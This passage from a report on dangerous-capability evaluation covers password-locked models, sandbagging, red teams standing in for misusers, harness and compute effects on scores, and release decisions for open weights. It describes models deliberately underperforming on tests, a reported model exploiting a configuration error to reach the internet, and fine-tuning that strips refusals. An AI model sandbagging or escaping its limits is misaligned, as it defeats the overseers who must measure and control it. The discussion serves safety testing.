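If a model sometimes succeeds before fine-tuning, and its successes aren't luck, fine-tuning has only made it more reliable. An attacker who can check the answers may not need fine-tuning, because at a 2% success rate, 128 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one correct answer.

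Complete failure is harder to interpret, especially on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of 128 attempts has an 88% chance of recording no successes. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, the tester will see its success rate on the whole task go from zero to about 35%, even though it could already do each step half the time. A locked model may also fail every attempt, because the lock is designed to hide the ability.

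### Training a weaker model on the same data

The tester can also fine-tune a weaker model on the same data. If the weaker model improves just as much, the data probably explains most of the gain. If it barely improves, some of the stronger model's gain must come from the model itself.

In this invented example, a tester fine-tunes a new model and an older, freely available one on the same examples. The threshold is 50%.

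| Dataset | New model, before and after | Older model, before and after | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long course in virology | 20% → 75% | 10% → 70% | Mostly the data |
| Thirty short examples | 20% → 75% | 10% → 15% | Mostly the new model |

The new model gets the same scores in both rows. An attacker with the first dataset gains very little by choosing the new model over the older one, but with the second dataset, the new model makes the attack possible.

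The comparison doesn't prove that the new model had the ability all along, because the model may just learn faster. But a model that can learn a dangerous skill from thirty examples is a concern either way, so the comparison is still useful. Its main weakness is that both models might already have had the ability, in which case the tester would wrongly conclude that it came from the data.

The locked-model experiments include something close to this test. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B, though generally much less accurate than they were with the password. The extra accuracy must have come from the locked models themselves, since copying Llama 7B's answers could not have produced it.

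Taylor and colleagues' single correct example sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything. Those models may have had some ability that the standard prompt didn't bring out, or the example may have taught them what kind of answer the test required. So a jump in score after one example suggests that the original test was too weak, but doesn't prove that the model was underperforming on purpose. Attempts to detect deliberate underperformance, rather than remove it, have had mixed results so far.

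### What hidden abilities show about undiscovered ones

The locked-model results are encouraging, but they come from models that researchers built with an ability and a way to unlock it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to be especially good at the tasks before hiding that performance. An ability that nobody has noticed may be less developed and harder to bring out. The lock is also a simple switch, whereas a natural failure to show an ability could depend on context in much more complicated ways.

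Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this concern on very small models that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that acquired the lock later. That is still a small number, but the task was a toy one, applying simple functions to strings of digits.

A bigger problem is that the tester lacks good examples. Nobody can write a correct example of an ability beyond that of any human, and reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues think their results with Llama 7B weaken the conclusions anyone can draw from such tests, because training on a weaker model's answers often left a lot of ability hidden.

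Steering has a similar problem, because it requires recordings of the model performing honestly. Le and colleagues used the password to get them. Without it, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance. Their method also failed on models with a more robust lock, even though those models still performed almost normally when given the password. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered at most 19% on the same models. A model can therefore keep an ability that none of the usual methods bring out, at least when someone has deliberately protected it. Le and colleagues did not test whether steering works on underperformance that arises naturally.

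Fine-tuning may fail to reveal some abilities for a different reason. A participant in another forum discussion suggested that a model might use knowledge to make plans without being able to state it, much as people can act on things they know subconsciously. Fine-tuning the model to state the knowledge might then fail, even though the model could still use it dangerously. This is speculation, and none of these experiments tests it.

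Unlike developers, the researchers could also enter the password to see how well the model could do. If fine-tuning took a locked model to 60% and the password took it to 80%, they knew that fine-tuning had missed 20 points. A developer whose model levels off at 60% can't tell whether that is the model's limit or the method's. The experiments help testers choose between methods, but they can't show how many abilities those methods miss in ordinary models.

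### When the distinction should affect the verdict

An attacker who has the weights ends up with the same dangerous model whether fine-tuning revealed the ability or added it. The verdict for that attacker should therefore depend on what the fine-tuning costs and whether the attacker can get the data. The time-indexed standard already works this way, because it counts any method within the actor's budget. A developer that plans to publish the weights knows that people will fine-tune them, and blaming whoever did the training, though it may be fair, won't undo the harm.

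Testers should still compare the model with others that attackers could fine-tune on the same data. This comparison measures how much danger the model adds, without requiring anyone to decide what the model could do before fine-tuning.

The distinction matters more for a hosted model that users can't fine-tune. If training only revealed the ability, users may find a prompt or scaffold that does the same. In the invented example at the start, fine-tuning took a model to 80%, and a new scaffold later took the unchanged model to 55%. The fine-tuning was expensive, so the 80% was weak evidence of what a scaffold might do. If thirty short examples had been enough, the developer would have had good reason to expect a scaffold like that one. If the model had needed a billion tokens of new research, a better prompt alone probably wouldn't have replaced them, although a scaffold that let the model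 search the literature might have.

The distinction also matters for a model acting on its own. A model that underperforms in tests could later use its hidden ability without further training. An ability that appears only after training on data the model doesn't have is less of a concern, unless the model can get the data and train a copy of itself.

A tester should report the best score after any fine-tuning the relevant actors could afford, along with the evidence on whether the original model already had the ability. When the concern is people who hold the weights, the score alone can determine whether the model crosses the threshold. For hosted models and models acting on their own, the evidence about the original model also matters. When that evidence is unclear, as it often will be, the developer should assume the ability was already there. A mistake would mean using stronger safeguards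 than necessary for a while, whereas if the developer wrongly assumes the ability was absent, users may find a prompt that elicits it before the next test.

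## How hard testers must try

Testers must decide how hard to look for the best score that the relevant actors could get out of a model before they can report it, so both standards need a rule for this. Under the timeless standard, no amount of effort is enough, so the rule can only set a stopping point. Under the time-indexed standard, testers have to try at least as hard as a particular actor would, so they need to know roughly what that actor would do.

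### What effort consists of

Effort includes staff time, expertise, scaffold design, the number of attempts at each task, and the computation allowed per attempt. More of one doesn't always make up for less of another. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off the task instructions, a thousand extra attempts won't help, but an engineer who reads the transcripts might fix the bug in an afternoon.

METR (2024) published guidelines on how to spend staff time. Testers work on practice tasks, sort the model's failures by how easy they are to fix, and then score the model on separate tasks. Testers should fix all "spurious" failures, such as bugs, refusals, or submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left, even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to fix those on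 the practice tasks, but can leave them unfixed in the final test. Fixing a third kind of failure may cause other failures. For example, a model that carefully checks every step may run out of tokens, but it may make more mistakes if it stops checking.

The aim is to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without doing all of it. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

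To match their effort to an actor's, testers need to know what skills and resources the actor has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, lists three things that vary between malicious actors: technical skill at elicitation, enough knowledge of the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and access to computation. A lone criminal using a hosted model might have public scaffolds, a few hundred dollars, and nobody to check the model's chemistry. A state might have stolen weights, its own scaffolds, and full-time specialists. Testers should match the actor on each of the three separately, because nobody knows how much extra computation makes up for the lack of a chemist.

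Expertise is the hardest thing to match between testers and the users they represent. If experts write the prompts for a test meant to represent novices, the result may overstate what novices could do. But a novice can copy an expert's prompt once somebody posts it, so testers should probably count any published technique as available to everyone.

The rest of AISI's protocol is a checklist for running the experiments. AISI tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, try all the prompting techniques that might help, and record both what worked and what didn't. It calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the craft as a set of evolving norms.

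Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have a similar obligation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that match both likely misusers and the model's expected use. It records practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "pass@5" scores, where a model passes if any of five attempts succeeds. Developers usually report such details in system cards, which they publish alongside a model. AISI finds that organisations don't yet report their limits on computation consistently. Without those limits, a reader who sees a low score can't tell which actor, if any, the testers matched.

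### When a red team can stand in for misusers

A failed test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but developers want an upper bound on what people will do with it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes four steps that could lead from the first to the second. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. Next, it elicits the best performance it can on the proxy. Finally, it uses the result to estimate an upper bound on the original measure.

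In the third step, the developer uses a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to stand in for the people it is worried about. The red team must be at least as dangerous as those people, which the developer checks mostly by comparing labor and skill. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists who are likely to try, and its members are probably more skilled. The red team is weaker than the whole open-source community, but it can read everything that community publishes, so terrorists who read the same work gain no advantage over it.

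The comparison holds only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Redwood doubts that a developer could assemble a red team that represents the entire machine learning research community as its methods improve. The timeless standard would require even more. Redwood suggests dividing time into short periods, treating the world as fixed within each, and testing again in each one. This is the time-indexed standard with an assessment window. Retesting works if the software stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond.

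Headcount can also be misleading, because a developer may give its red team very little time. A hundred people working for two weeks before a launch put in 200 person-weeks, fewer than the 520 that ten people put in over a year. Redwood's comparison is convincing for isolated criminals, but much less so for a state that can keep a large team on the problem for as long as it likes.

### What a model might do unprompted

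The other danger is that something in deployment triggers behaviour that never appeared in testing, even though no one is trying to misuse the model. Redwood considers this case harder, because the model itself may be holding back, so hiring more skilled testers isn't enough. Redwood examines two ways to deal with this.

The first is to prompt a helpful-only model. The argument that this reveals the model's full ability goes as follows:

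1. The developer lists the reasons the model might underperform. It might be sandbagging, it might still be averse to causing harm, or it might be imitating what a human would do instead of doing its best.
2. Training the model to be helpful removes any habit that also shows up during that training. An aversion to harm probably does, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks.
3. The developer argues separately that whatever remains is unlikely.

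The third step is the weak one. A model that sandbags only on the few tasks that matter most would rarely do so in ordinary training, so training wouldn't remove the habit. Redwood suggests looking for signs of this, such as a score that falls below the trend from earlier models, or a model that fails easy problems while solving harder ones. Sandbagging on only a few tasks is easier to notice than sandbagging widely, which training might remove. But these signs help only if testers know what score to expect. Nobody knows how good a model should be at manipulating its own internal activity to fool a detector, so testers wouldn't notice a suspiciously low score on that task.

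The second way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This gives a bound on the model's capability only if three conditions hold, any of which can fail: a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour.

Suppose a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other models, the split will leave that task out of training half the time. The developer can't easily solve this by training on the test task, because the model might learn a skill it didn't have. For example, even a model as weak as GPT-2 could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt. A model might also notice that it didn't write its training examples, imitate them well, and still underperform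 when it writes its own text.

The penalty fails if people can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work. This can happen well before models are better than humans at everything, because models often work differently from humans. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. Training a model to copy the humans could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own methods, but the model may avoid trying those that would reveal its ability. Redwood thinks people could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try.

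Even a correct penalty may not be enough. Good demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. If a model sandbags rarely, training puts little pressure on it to stop, which matters when a single success would be dangerous. Redwood also considers models that deliberately interfere with their own training, but it is more worried about ordinary failures like these. It concludes that how well elicitation works is a messy empirical question. The password-locked experiments are one way to study it.

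### Arguments that a model is unable to do harm

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm, regardless of its users' goals or its own. Such an argument usually rests on the premises that causing the harm requires a certain ability, that a model with that ability would pass a certain test, and that this model failed the test even though the testers tried hard enough.

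The last premise is easy to overlook. Let e₀ be the best method the testers found, and let E be the set of methods the actor could use. The testers know that P(M, e₀) < T. To conclude that the actor can't reach the threshold, they also need

P(M, e) ≤ P(M, e₀) + m for every e in E,

where m is a safety margin small enough that P(M, e₀) + m is still below T. The test score doesn't support this premise. For human misusers, the support comes from comparing the red team with the attackers. For a model acting on its own, it comes from the arguments against sandbagging. A developer could therefore have good reason to say that criminals can't use its model for an attack, but no good reason to say that the model couldn't carry one out itself, even though both claims rest on the same score.

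These arguments can become circular. To trust a low score, the developer has to show that the model can't sandbag convincingly. That is also a claim of inability, and the model might sandbag on the test for it too. Redwood thought that models at the time could barely do the deceptive reasoning required, so prompting a helpful-only version was good enough. A developer can't assume the same of later models without checking.

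### One model, two scores on the same day

The premise about testers' effort can matter a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results from ARC Prize, which ran the model on its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

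In the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version. ARC Prize tested both harnesses with several settings for how much the model should reason, including these four:

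| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The better harness was also cheaper at every setting. The most expensive run in the table scored 35.2%, so spending is a poor measure of how hard a tester has tried.

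OpenAI had found a similar problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness then in use discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much output. Most of the original failure therefore looks spurious, in METR's terms.

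OpenAI recommends comparing models using the settings its customers get. It has an obvious interest in a higher score in these comparisons, whereas a higher score in a test for dangerous capabilities would bring it more work. The recommendation makes at least as much sense for dangerous capability tests, because an attacker with an ordinary account can use the same settings. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for a different purpose, to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface.

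Neither result shows that Astra is dangerous. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with fixed rules and clear goals, and its score measures how efficiently a player acts compared with people. The games also reward remembering what happened many moves ago, so better memory may help more here than on a short biology question. On a dangerous task, however, a gap this large would put the same model above an 80% threshold in one test and below it in the other. The gap can also distort comparisons between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

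### Results by computation budget

Models also do better on tests for dangerous capabilities when testers let them work for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests run alongside the security company Irregular. Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the tokens per attempt added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a threshold.

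Larger token budgets affect results most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. AISI also reports that two recent models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks even with the smaller budget. Testing those models on harder tasks would be more informative than giving them a larger budget.

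AISI researchers then tried larger budgets in other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. A much larger budget than usual added about 12 percentage points to scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but almost nothing on a medical benchmark. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, another AI safety research group, found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period it studied. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's cyber results, since McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the task.

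Test results also depend on how testers use the tokens. On a set of difficult academic questions, letting models revise their answers added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 without it. Testers should therefore give the model the feedback an attacker would have. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, while a novice trying to grow a pathogen may wait weeks and misread the result.

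Splitting a budget into ten shorter attempts raised success on the same academic questions from 42% to 61%. On tasks done at a computer terminal, it raised success only from 66% to 72%, and the newest models generally gained least from splitting. An average success rate of 25% often means that the model nearly always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, so we can't assume that ten attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success.

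In this invented example, a hosted model's success rate on hacking tasks rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the budget. The threshold is 50%, and a million tokens cost $0.20.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Verdict if testing stops here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | $0.20 | 10% | Under |
| 10 million | $2 | 25% | Under |
| 100 million | $20 | 40% | Under |
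| 1 billion | $200 | 55% | Over |

The model crosses the threshold at about 460 million tokens, or $93 per attempt. A tester who runs 100 tasks five times each, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, spends $10,000 and finds the model below the threshold. An attacker with a single target can spend $200 and have a better than even chance of success on a typical task. The total cost of a test is therefore a poor measure of whether it matched an attacker's effort. To match it, the tester has to spend as much on each task as the attacker would spend on one target.

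### When to stop

McFadyen and colleagues check whether a score is still rising when the budget runs out. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and express it as percentage points per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

They count a curve as levelled off if g is below 1. In the invented example g is 15, so the tester who stopped at 100 million tokens should have kept going. On AISI's set of 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But this measure is sensitive. With five attempts at each task, two extra successes in the last doubling are enough to count as improvement. AISI is working on a related rule, a "minimum informative budget", which would check whether the hardest tasks a model can solve have stopped getting harder as the budget grows.

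Under the timeless standard, the natural point to stop testing is when the score plateaus, because a plateau isn't defined in terms of any particular actor. But a plateau applies only to one setup. A score can level off because of a time limit or a scaffold that loses track of earlier work, then rise again once somebody fixes the problem. Some scores don't level off within any budget a tester can afford. In AISI's simulated networks, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

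Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On hard tasks it tends to fall at first, as larger budgets produce the first successes, and then rise as models use up tokens on hopeless attempts. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but it could be a poor test of a threshold, because an attacker who badly wants to get into one hospital network won't stop at the most economical point. In the invented example, a success costs $2 at the smallest budget and about $364 at the largest, so the tester would stop at 1 million tokens with a score of 10%.

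Under the time-indexed standard, testers can stop at the actor's budget, even if the score is still rising. The verdict applies only to actors with that budget, and the developer should say so. If the full budget is too expensive to test, testers can run several smaller ones and extrapolate. Scores of 10%, 25% and 40% in the example point to 55% at a billion tokens. The curve might flatten before then, but a developer that wants to pass the model should have to show that it does. For a model acting on its own inside a company, the budget is the computation the company lets it use, which may be far more than any criminal could afford.

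A simpler rule is parity with legitimate users, which means testers give the model at least the tools, settings and computation that the developer's customers get. The reason is that someone who wants to misuse the model can pose as a customer. Outsiders can easily check parity by comparing the test setup with the product. The rule would have prevented testing Sol with a harness that threw away its reasoning. But parity should be a minimum, because customers have little reason to search for dangerous abilities, and anyone who steals the weights can do things that no customer can.

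Whichever rule testers use, METR would have them declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. If that team raises the score from 35% to 55% in a month, the first testers stopped too early, whatever their budget.

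## Whether a verdict can be corrected after release

If another team raises a released model's score from 35% to 55%, past a threshold of 50%, the developer learns that its verdict was wrong. If the developer hosts the model, it can still restrict or withdraw access, but it can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen.

Whether the developer can correct a verdict after release may decide which standard fits. A time-indexed verdict can be wrong for a while without doing too much damage, provided the developer can act when it discovers the error. Otherwise, the first verdict has to hold for as long as anyone would want to misuse the model, even with methods nobody has invented yet.

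### Releasing now or waiting

Suppose a developer has tested a model and found it below the threshold. It can release the model now or test for another six months. All the figures here are invented:

- There is a 10% chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability that someone will find after release. Six more months of testing would cut this to 5%, because the developer would find and fix half of these problems first.
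- Waiting costs $20 million in lost benefits.
- Once someone finds the capability, misuse does $20 million of damage a month.
- If the developer hosts the model, it notices and withdraws it after three months. Withdrawal costs $40 million, so the total loss is $100 million.
- If the developer has published the weights, misuse continues for 30 months, until the model is too outdated to be worth using. The total loss is $600 million.

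| | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted model | 10% × $100m = $10m | $20m + 5% × $100m = $25m | Release now |
| Published weights | 10% × $600m = $60m | $20m + 5% × $600m = $50m | Wait |

Waiting is worthwhile when it costs less than the loss from a mistake multiplied by the reduction in the chance of one. With these numbers, the loss must exceed $400 million. The model and the test results are the same in both rows, so a developer can reasonably release a hosted model on evidence that would be too weak to justify publishing it.

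The result in the first row also depends on the developer's security, because a developer can't withdraw a stolen copy of its model. If thieves would do $5 billion of damage with a dangerous model, a chance of theft of just over 6% is enough to make waiting the better choice for the hosted model too.

The example also overstates what withdrawal can achieve, because it spreads the damage evenly over time. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a single attack might do all the damage. If the chance of such an attack is 5% a month, the chance of at least one is 14% over three months and 79% over 30 months. Withdrawing the model early makes an attack much less likely but can't undo one that has already happened.

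Developers can act quickly once they know about a problem. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its monitors detected one of them exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. But those monitors check for misbehaviour by models inside the company. A new scaffold built outside the company for a released model may go unnoticed for months, which would delay any instruction to halt.

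### OpenAI's test before publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the harder version of this decision in August 2025, when it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing an open-weight model should cover a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". This is close to a timeless standard with a limit on the attacker's resources.

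*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker who has technical expertise, strong tools for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who can collect specialised data but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little effect on the model's abilities. It then trained the model to do as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, its third category, because gpt-oss was not close to the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

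OpenAI compared the result with its hosted model o3, which it had judged below the High threshold in both fields. In biology it also compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what publishing gpt-oss would give attackers that they didn't already have.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
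| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Usually the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Never better | Not compared |

Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology after fine-tuning came from removing refusals and from web browsing, but in cybersecurity the original model already complied and rarely gained anything from browsing. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level in either field even after fine-tuning, and the company published the weights.

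The study has several weaknesses, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. The training data was fairly small and had gaps, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A determined attacker could go beyond fine-tuning and put back the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

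The cybersecurity result seems the most likely to go out of date. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early, which a better scaffold might fix. OpenAI used simple scaffolds and notes that more elaborate ones had improved hacking performance in other studies. It tried several alternatives to its main training method, but none added more than four percentage points.

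However thorough the test was, it used the methods of 2025, and OpenAI relied on it for a decision it can't reverse. The decision is easier to defend because gpt-oss was not far ahead of other open models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The larger gpt-oss model scores about 141 on it. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier scores about 146, although the margins of error overlap, and Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scores about 152. Someone who invents a powerful new elicitation method in 2027 will probably use it on a newer model, so OpenAI's verdict only had to hold for perhaps a year or two. A developer whose open model is far more capable than any other can't count on its verdict having to hold for such a short time.

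### Tests of later open models

OpenAI's study, citing Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 reports from 2024, says that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate is nearly useless for judging an open-weight model.

Much of the public evidence about the strongest open models of 2026 comes from outsiders who tested them after publication. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June. It concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still well behind the best closed American models. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working exploits for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's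 research page *Open-weight models*.

These results don't show whether Z.ai ran its own worst-case test before publishing. They are useful to defenders but came too late to affect the release. Government review doesn't fill this gap either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. If reversibility matters, open models should take priority, because their weights can't be recalled after release.

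### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to make the first verdict last longer by leaving less for later methods to find. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, so that their models never learned it.

The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list. In the strictest version, they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data and found no loss of ability on subjects other than biology.

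O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed from the training data. The models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and some failed even when O'Brien and colleagues used ordinary encyclopedia articles for the fine-tuning. This difference makes sense if safeguards added after training mostly hide knowledge that is still in the model, since an attacker has to teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks.

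The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least ten thousand times as much to spend. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably afford thousands of steps, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The researchers who built the dataset used in these attacks reported spending over $200,000 on it and its tests. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, though one group could share it with the rest.

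A more immediate limit of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. An attacker who can find the right passages could also read them without a model, so the model may add little in these cases, though it could still help a novice who can't understand the passages alone.

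The method may also work for only some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking ability is probably hard to filter out, because a model can learn much of what it needs from ordinary programming. Developers also have to filter thoroughly. For example, OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

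The evidence so far comes from small models and multiple-choice questions about harmless related knowledge. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but as of August 2025 none had published precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a developer's filtering is closer to OpenAI's or to O'Brien and colleagues'.

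### What developers promise to do about a missed capability

Developers that keep control of a model's weights still have to decide when to use that control. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company learned that it had under-elicited a deployed model and that the model had the abilities it had tested for, it would stop offering the model to new customers. It would then check whether existing customers' uses were risky enough to count as a safety emergency. If they were, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving those customers responsibly.

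Anthropic expected it would rarely have to withdraw a model completely, because of its 6× buffer. But if a new scaffold pushed a model past the entire buffer at once, refusing new customers would not stop an attacker who already had an account.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no explicit rule for withdrawing a model. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. That helps when somebody defeats a safeguard, but it may not help when OpenAI has missed a capability, because a model judged to be below High may not have the relevant safeguards.

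Two other provisions come closer. The Safety Advisory Group can fast-track a report when a change in OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety requires an urgent response, and the board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership. OpenAI can therefore withdraw a model, and can consider doing so quickly, but it hasn't committed to withdrawing one under any stated conditions. Someone relying on a time-indexed verdict would want to know what a company will do if the verdict turns out to be wrong, and Anthropic's old rule at least specified the first step.

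### If open models are close behind

Withdrawing a hosted model may achieve little if attackers can soon download an equally capable one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better.

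This definition of catching up is generous. If an open model has to score strictly higher than the older closed model, the gap grows to six months. Epoch also says its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that private testers may run open models through outside services that degrade their performance.

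Epoch's index measures general ability, so it doesn't show when open models will reach any particular dangerous capability. It also doesn't show what a model could do after fine-tuning or with the best scaffold. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that such comparisons use simple test setups instead of the software that developers train their models to work with.

Estimates for cybersecurity alone are a little higher. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

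With gaps this short, the value of withdrawing a model depends heavily on when the problem is discovered. In the report's original example, someone publishes a scaffold in month nine that takes a hosted model over the threshold. By then a comparable open model has probably been available for a few months, and the scaffold may work on that too, so withdrawing the hosted model would do little good. If someone had found the same scaffold in month one, withdrawal could have gained three to six months before the open model appeared. A developer that wants to be able to correct its verdict should therefore test hardest just before release and in the first few months afterwards.

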